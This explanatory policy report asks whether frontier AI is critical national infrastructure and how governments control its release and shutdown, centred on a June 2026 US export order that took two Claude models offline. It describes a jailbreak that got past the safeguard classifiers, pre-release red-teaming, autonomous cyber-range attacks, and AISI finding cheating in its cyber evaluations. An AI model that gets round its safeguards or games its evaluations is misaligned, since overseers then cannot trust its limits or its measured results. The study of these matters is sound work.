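# Is frontier AI critical national infrastructure, and how should governments control its release and shutdown?

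## What critical infrastructure is and how frontier AI is supplied

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems a country cannot safely do without, such as its electricity grid, water supply and banks. In June 2026, a United States export-control order led Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to take its two most capable models offline worldwide. Politicians in allied countries responded that access to frontier AI had become critical infrastructure. To judge whether they were right and, if so, what power a government should have over release and shutdown, we first need to know what the term covers and which part of an AI service they meant.

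### The legal definitions

Congress adopted the U.S. definition of critical infrastructure in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section (42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)), covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these. Because it includes virtual assets, an AI model is not excluded for being software.

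The sentence defines "vital" only by consequence, so a thing is vital if losing it would debilitate the country. Its popularity or revenue counts only so far as it bears on that. Not every part of a vital sector qualifies. *Critical Infrastructures* (Moteff, Copeland and Fischer, 2003), a report for the US Congress, illustrates this with the bridges over the Potomac around Washington. The little-noticed rail bridge would be harder to lose than the Woodrow Wilson Bridge, which most observers would pick as critical because it carries the busiest highway. Drivers could take other routes, slowly and at some cost, but the nearest north-south replacement for the rail bridge is more than 40 miles to the west. On this reasoning, heavy use makes something critical only if substitutes are also lacking, and the same applies to an AI model.

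"Incapacity" is wider than destruction. An undamaged power station that cannot run is incapacitated, and the definition does not restrict the cause, which might be a bomb, a software fault, a bankruptcy or a government order. A model that its supplier has switched off is therefore incapacitated too. It is less clear how long an outage must last to count. In the same section, Congress made it national policy that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable", so it evidently expected some outages and thought them tolerable.

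The remaining term, "debilitating", is the hardest part of the test to meet. A 1997 presidential commission, whose glossary Moteff and colleagues reproduce, described the debilitated state as "a condition of defense or economic security characterized by ineffectualness". Higher costs and a week of disruption fall well short of that. But the same glossary defined economic security as confidence that a nation's goods and services can compete in world markets while real incomes hold up or rise. Under that definition, a country whose firms lost frontier AI while their foreign rivals kept it might be able to argue that the loss was debilitating, even if no hospital failed and no power was cut. The argument is possible but not strong, because the glossary predates the statute and is not part of it.

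None of this is precise, and officials have applied it loosely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the federal database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and by then included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear plants and dams. A later, stricter list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top category. An issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that thirty years of broadening have weakened the strategic value of the term "critical infrastructure". A government could therefore list frontier AI without proving much, and the more important question is whether frontier AI would belong among the most critical assets.

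The British test is easier to meet in some respects. *Critical National Infrastructure*, published by the UK's protective security agency (NPSA), gives the official definition. It counts essential workers as well as systems, and it applies where "loss or compromise" *could* do major damage to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The American definition uses "would" instead of "could". The British definition also covers "integrity", so a model that an intruder had altered to give subtly wrong answers might qualify even if it stayed online.

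The European Union applies its threshold at a different point. Its older law, *Council Directive 2008/114/EC* (2008), required both that an asset be essential to vital functions and that its disruption have a significant impact. Under the present law, an asset need only be "necessary for the provision of an essential service", in the wording reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Critical infrastructure* page. Member states then narrow the field by deciding which organisations are "critical entities", and only those organisations have the duties. *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) gives the reason for the change, which is that guarding individual assets had failed to prevent all disruptions in a connected economy. A member state identifies entities whose critical infrastructure is on its own territory, so a model that serves users in Lyon from computers in Virginia would be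 hard to bring under the directive.

Australia lists the sectors and classes of asset it treats as critical infrastructure. The compilation of its statute that the Australian Government (2026) published in June defines asset classes ranging from liquid fuel to food and grocery. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI)* page lists eleven sectors, and AI is not one of them. The closest is data storage or processing, which the Australian Government defines to include any "data processing service". On a plain reading, that might include a hosted model. If it does not, the minister may still privately declare an asset critical under the Australian Government's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021).

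### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users have neither and reach the model through a chain of suppliers.

An engineer at a water company might ask a writing assistant to summarise an inspection report. The assistant is an application, often made by a firm that has no frontier model of its own. It sends the text over the internet to a hosted service, where the model's developer or a partner checks that the account is in good standing and accepts the request. The service runs on a cloud platform, which is computing capacity rented out by a company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft. Specialised processors in a data centre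 hold the model's weights, perform the calculation and return the summary, so the engineer never possesses any part of the model.

A failure at any of these layers stops the service, but how much else stops depends on the failure. The UK government's *Data centres* (2026) describes how two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in the heat of July 2022, taking down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals. Everything running in those data centres stopped. When a developer closes an account, one customer loses access to one model, and the processors carry on with other work. It can also withdraw the model from every customer at once.

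The application layer also makes the other layers hard to see. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water systems between December 2025 and April 2026. At all but one operator, staff were using public AI tools outside official channels, and some interviewees estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of people did so. Such an operator cannot easily tell which model its work depends on, or what would stop if a supplier withdrew it. The interviewees reported no use in safety-critical tasks and no use of autonomous agents, though managers may not know about everything their staff do with these tools.

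All of this describes hosted models, which run on computers their supplier controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can stop issuing new versions, and a cloud company can refuse to run the model for a particular customer, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so access can't be fully withdrawn as it can with a hosted model. This gives users who fear being cut off a strong reason to favour open weights, and officials who fear what the model can do a strong reason to oppose them.

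### Four candidates for the label

The claim that frontier AI is critical infrastructure might therefore refer to the data centres, the cloud, the model or the company. The *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* from the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, describes how government departments separate these by mapping the essential function, then the systems that provide it, then the organisations that operate those systems. Politicians who talk about "access" to AI have a function in mind, but legal designations mostly apply to systems and organisations.

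Data centres have the best-established claim to being critical infrastructure. The UK designated them as critical national infrastructure in 2024, though the designation did not impose minimum security requirements. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that Singapore's parliament passed a bill on 7 October 2026 that will require licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. Both governments wanted to protect patient records, payments and email, none of which depends on a frontier model. The UK government defines a data centre service as a physical structure with a computer hall, electricity, cooling and security. The definition doesn't cover the software the computers run, so a country could protect every data centre in its territory and still lose access to a model overnight.

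Cloud computing has nearly as strong a claim to be critical infrastructure, because many services often rely on the same provider and fail together, as Singapore's minister Tan Kiat How said in the debate. British regulations already cover cloud computing as a separate category, and a bill now before Parliament would regulate data centres as well. Mondaq's article *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that both sets of duties might apply to the same operation where a cloud company owns its data centres and uses them only for its own cloud, and that Microsoft has asked for an exclusion. The legal line between data centres and the cloud is still in dispute, and drawing one between the cloud and the AI models that run on it will be no easier.

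When a model becomes unavailable, the model itself is what people miss. It could in principle meet the American definition as a "virtual" asset, but it would be awkward to designate because developers replace their models so often that a list of named versions would soon be out of date. Rival models also do similar work. A model with a close substitute is like the Potomac highway bridge, while one without is like the rail bridge.

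A company outlasts its models, and recent law tends to focus on organisations. The European Union designates "critical entities". A presidential memorandum of 2024 told American officials to identify "Systemically Important Entities", organisations that control infrastructure whose failure would cascade across the country. The British bill would let regulators designate a "critical supplier". Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) page summarises the test as whether an incident that stopped the supplier's deliveries would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life. An AI developer could meet that test if enough regulated firms came to rely on it. Designating the company looks the most workable of the four options, because a government can give instructions to a company but not to a set of weights. It also gives an allied government the least control if the company,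 its staff and its weights are all in the United States.

### Dependence and hazard

A state may want control over a technology for two separate reasons. The first is dependence, where harm results if a service stops, and the second is hazard, where harm results if the technology runs, spreads or falls into the wrong hands.

For decades, official documents have grouped infrastructure that provides essential services with sites that need protection because they are dangerous, sometimes explicitly. The Cabinet Office's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019) distinguishes some sites, such as civil nuclear and chemical sites, that are "not critical to the maintenance of essential services" but need protection because of the danger they could pose to the public. Its plan for the chemicals sector concentrates on preventing casualties after a release and has little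 to do with maintaining the supply of chemicals. Moteff and colleagues traced a similar change in the United States, where lists that began with what the economy and the armed forces need came to include nuclear materials, biological agents and toxic chemicals.

A city's water supply illustrates dependence. People suffer when it stops, so governments call for spare capacity, fast repair and a duty to keep supplying. Contaminated water also does harm, but even then the aim is to restore the supply of clean water. A stock of dangerous pathogens in a laboratory freezer illustrates hazard. Destroying it would deprive researchers of material but wouldn't affect households. The danger is that the pathogens could get out, so the suitable powers are licensing, containment and, if necessary, destruction.

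A nuclear power station is both essential and dangerous, since homes draw electricity from it and an accident could contaminate the surrounding area. Under the European Union's directive on critical entities, electricity generation can include the parts of a nuclear plant that transmit power, while the specifically nuclear elements stay under nuclear law.

The statutory definitions of critical infrastructure are mainly about dependence. The American one covers assets whose "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating, which excludes a pathogen stock, however dangerous. A chemical plant can qualify because destroying it would release poison, but deleting a model's weights releases nothing harmful. The American text therefore offers little support for state control of frontier AI on the grounds that the models are dangerous. The British wording offers slightly more, since "compromise"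 could perhaps cover the theft of weights by a hostile state. The politicians who called frontier AI critical infrastructure in June 2026 were making a claim about dependence, but the export-control order they opposed was a type of measure meant to stop dangerous things from spreading.

If frontier AI is both a service people depend on and a hazard, its design and regulation have to serve conflicting aims. To keep the service running, a government will want several suppliers, copies in several places, long notice before any withdrawal, and no single person able to stop it. To be sure it can shut the technology down, it will want few copies, all tightly guarded, and one switch that works immediately. But that switch is a single point of failure for everyone who relies on the service, and each spare copy is one more thing to find and stop in a shutdown. As more hospitals and utilities build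 a model into their work, an order to stop it would do more harm, so the threat of such an order becomes less credible.

A power grid with enough spare capacity can lose a reactor without a blackout, because electricity from one plant is as good as electricity from another. How well users can cope with losing a frontier model depends on whether another model can do the same work, how much worse it would do it, and whether the order that stopped the first model also applies to the replacement.

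## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had switched both off by Friday night. In between, United States officials learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using either model without a government licence. They withdrew the order eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model. The case is therefore the best available evidence on how such a power works in practice.

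### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release because they can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin of safety.

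Before release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests models) and private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They were looking for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, though Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower ones were likely.

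It is less clear whether the government approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, cites another person close to the company who said that the government had approved deployment. The second claim is stronger, and both come from Anthropic's side. In any case, The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) notes that an executive order signed earlier that month gave the government no means of stopping a release.

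The events that led to the order began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing, found a jailbreak of Fable and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

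Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told on a 1 p.m. Eastern call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. Anthropic did not meet that deadline. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

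Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Bloomberg obtained the letter and quoted it in a report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

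Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order therefore covered a German engineer working in Chicago on a visa as fully as one in Berlin, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept a service going for customers it had vetted, which is roughly how Mythos 5 came back.

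All Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who lost its best models could fall back on the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to a rival. That loss is much milder than the failure of a hospital's data centre, which limits what we can learn about dependence from the episode. The users with the most to lose were probably those relying on Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. The policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in The Irish Times, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose because it cut off allies just when they were meant to be using the model for defence.

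### How access came back

Negotiations began immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, a day after more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The two sides had reached an impasse by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a second letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough to let "certain trusted partners" use the model (quoted in Reddie, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

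So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, while the version built to be safe for the public stayed off. This makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about which safeguards it had. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the approved users as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The government's decision to give these organisations access first modestly supports the claim that frontier AI matters to essential services, but it doesn't show that those services would have failed without the model.

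On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that exports, transfers and deemed exports of the two models no longer needed a licence. Frenkel and Swanson quote his letter to Anthropic, which credited the company with having "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline. It had been on the market for less than four days before the shutdown.

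Mythos 5 had never been a public product and did not become one. On 30 June, Anthropic said it had restored access for the approved US organisations and was still coordinating with the government to extend it to the other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. The next day it announced that access to both models was "now restored", but did not say whether every earlier partner had it back. By then Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner. It was still working out with officials who should get the model, so the government kept some influence after the legal requirement ended.

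As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and passes what it blocks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" for releases but did not elaborate, so it is hard to know how much of the settlement the government required and how much Anthropic offered.

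### The disputed cause

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI "czar", gave the administration's account on X the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" imposed controls only after Amodei declined. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

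Anthropic described a much less serious finding. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but said that every model it had tested could produce that demonstration, including its own older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, a foreign intelligence service denied access to Fable could still have got this particular ability from another model.

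Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, which has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Sacks defended the order but offered no contrary technical findings.

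The two sides were partly measuring different things. Anthropic compared the jailbroken Fable with what an attacker could already get elsewhere, and by that measure the Amazon report showed very little. Sacks was worried about the barrier between Fable and Mythos. If one technique got through, officials could reasonably wonder what the next might reach, even though the first had reached only routine work. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. To someone who held that view, it would matter little that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The position's weakness is that it depends on a more serious jailbreak that nobody had found.

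Accounts of whether Anthropic "refused" differ less than they seem to. Sources on both sides say that officials asked the company to take the model down and that it argued the jailbreak was minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But Anthropic's eventual fix was a newly trained classifier, announced eighteen days later, so if the deadline really was 90 minutes, the company could have met it only by withdrawing the model.

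Suspicions about China may have mattered as much as the jailbreak. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, add that the administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos access and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Press accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

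An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak. Some observers suspected the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied this. In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about Jassy's role. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was CAISI's job.

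The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was, but it doesn't show why the government acted. Fear of Chinese access would fit the legal ground in Lutnick's letter rather better than the jailbreak does.

### The powers the Commerce Department cited

The order used the Export Administration Regulations, which Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally the bureau publishes the items and destinations that need a licence, and exporters check whether they are affected. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation.

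Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the bureau has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world. The bureau also sent it without the review by other departments that a licence application would receive. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

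Lutnick cited two powers. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the rule concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered every country, including those not on the list, such as Portugal.

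The Commerce Department could reply that only a general ban would prevent diversion, because Anthropic couldn't tell the dentist from an intelligence officer using a Portuguese account. This is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic admits it can't verify nationality. But if it justifies a worldwide ban, the regulation's list of countries no longer limits anything, because almost any online service could be misused in the same way. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

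The second power, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is a better basis for a worldwide rule because it isn't limited to military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had first followed the interagency and public-notice process that, on their reading, another part of section 4817 requires. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked for the evidence of military-intelligence use. Kessler's answer in July covered the procedure for "is informed" letters in general, and it doesn't resolve whether section 4817 requires anything more.

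The government can also use either power only if there is something to control. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint needed to make a chip. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos is needed to develop, produce or use. It adds that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The word "models" has been in the regulations' definition of technology since at least 1996, so it is very unlikely to have been meant to cover AI models like these.

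The department had already given up a clearer legal basis for such an order. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights on the control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if Fable 5 is controlled technology, the Commerce Department must still show that letting somebody use it is an export, which is the weakest step in its case.

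Export ordinarily means sending or taking something out of the country. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, the model stays on its servers and only the answer to the prompt crosses the border. For a foreign national in the United States, the department needs a deemed export, which the regulations define as a "release" of technology or source code. That definition fits an Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights, but it fits poorly for a customer, who types a question and reads a reply without seeing the weights, the design or the code.

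The bureau's own past positions count against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website. In a 2016 rule, the bureau also said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

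One good argument for the department's position is that access allows distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can then acquire much of what makes the model valuable without obtaining its weights. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this argument, since it has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have copied its models in this way.

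But export law already covers a similar problem with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can slowly work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the rule on deemed exports still excludes object code. Harvard Law Review argues that if handing someone a program they could laboriously reverse-engineer isn't a release, it is hard to see why answering their questions should be. The comparison is imperfect because the object-code exclusion applies to deemed exports within the United States and does not directly decide the position of users abroad. For those users, though, the department still has to explain what left the country.

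Rozenshtein proposes a different argument, that the technology may be the model's answer rather than the model itself. If Fable tells someone how to build a tool for attacking computer networks, and that tool is a controlled item, the answer may be information "necessary" to develop it. That argument avoids the problem of release, because the user has clearly received the answer. It seems the most promising theory for the government because it matches what officials feared.

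This theory justifies only a much smaller order. Most of what a model writes has nothing to do with any controlled item, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular outputs. To justify banning all use by foreigners, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers. That argument depends on how serious the disputed jailbreak was. If it was as grave as Sacks said, a blanket ban was at least a reasonable precaution, but if it elicited only what Haiku 4.5 could do, the theory gives the order almost no support.

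Anthropic had another possible defence in 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which exempts software that has been widely disseminated. Fable was widely available in the sense that hundreds of millions of people could use it, but none of them had a copy. This defence would also be hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive any part of the model.

Commentators disagree about whether the order as a whole is lawful. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use is an export. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". The two reporters question whether it would survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The doubters are more convincing about ordinary customers, but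 the government has a much stronger case on Anthropic's foreign employees who handle weights. Rozenshtein notes, however, that those employees may include the people needed to repair the safeguards.

### Why sanctions law fits no better

Sanctions law looks more suitable at first, because it can cover services. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers exports and many other kinds of transactions with foreigners. The Office's Russia sanctions already extend to certain cloud-based services. A government using this Act would not need to prove that a prompt and a reply "release" anything.

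It would face other obstacles instead. The Berman Amendment, which Congress wrote into the Act, bars the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials" such as publications and films, and a model's answers arguably count too. Sanctions under the Act also require a declared national emergency. The closest existing one, in Executive Order 13873, was designed to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the United States, so it would be a poor basis for stopping an American company from serving Canadians. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter, which allowed the Commerce Department to act within an afternoon.

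The Commerce Department cannot easily use the helpful parts either, because its powers come from a different statute. The Treasury's view that a transaction can include a cloud service therefore does not determine what "release" means in the export regulations.

### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint, in which the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform. Legion has employees in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute, and it also cited the protection for informational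 materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

Legion LegalTech dropped its suit, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented the company. The quick resolution helped Legion's business, but it meant that no judge decided whether the order was lawful. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". Her complaint was about dependence on AI, while the order was meant to contain a hazard.

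The government has kept the option of issuing another such order. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. A developer with a new model to sell may well cooperate rather than spend months finding out whether a court would agree that the bureau has this power.

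Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, including access through cloud services. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still there in early August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page.

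Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover remote use. One chamber's vote is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove a doubt. People who want stricter controls also describe this gap, which is stronger evidence. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement published while Fable was offline, calls the gap a "dangerous loophole" that lets foreign adversaries use American technology they are not allowed to buy.

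FDD Action gives the example of advanced AI chips, which a Chinese company might rent over the internet. The chips are already controlled items, so the Commerce Department lacks only the authority to control remote access to them. Fable 5 was not a controlled item before 12 June. If the bill became law, the department would have a much stronger basis for treating the use of a hosted model as an export, but it would still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

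## Does national power now depend on frontier AI?

Legal definitions of critical infrastructure are based on what a country would lose if something stopped working. Advocates of AI leadership claim more broadly that a country's standing in the world now depends on having the best models. A term from project scheduling helps make that claim precise enough to test.

The critical path of a project is the chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project. Suppose builders need ten days for a roof and six for the wiring, can do both at once, and must finish both before they plaster. The roof is on the critical path, because each day lost there pushes the plastering back by a day. The wiring has four days of slack, so a three-day delay there doesn't hold up the project, and a seven-day delay holds it up by three days. In general, the delay to the project is the delay to the step minus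 that step's slack, or zero if the slack is larger.

A frontier model is critical to a country only if losing it would set back something the country needs, even after the next-best model and the people who used to do the work had taken over what they could.

Those who link AI to national power tend to make similar claims. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opens by predicting that countries which harness AI successfully "will shape the scientific, economic, and geopolitical trajectory of the 21st century". *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, calls AI leadership essential to American security and economic strength. Anthropic warns that if authoritarian governments lead at the frontier, they may use AI for repression and for military advantage over democracies. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell frontier models, so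 they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their claims also differ slightly. OpenAI's prediction is about how well countries use AI, which they might do with last year's models, while Anthropic's warning is about who has the best models.

The claim that national power depends on frontier models needs four premises:

1. Frontier models change outcomes in cyber security, defence, research or the economy.
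2. They do so by a significant margin over the next-best substitute.
3. Few suppliers can provide them.
4. A country that lost them could not recover quickly.

### What frontier models change

The evidence is strongest in cyber security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude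 Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Cooling Tower is a cyber range built around industrial systems, and no model had solved it before.

These tests are easier than real attacks. AISI gave the model initial access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but says it cannot be sure the model can attack well-defended ones. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to treat exact success rates with caution.

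Project Glasswing provides evidence from real software. R&D World (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In total, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

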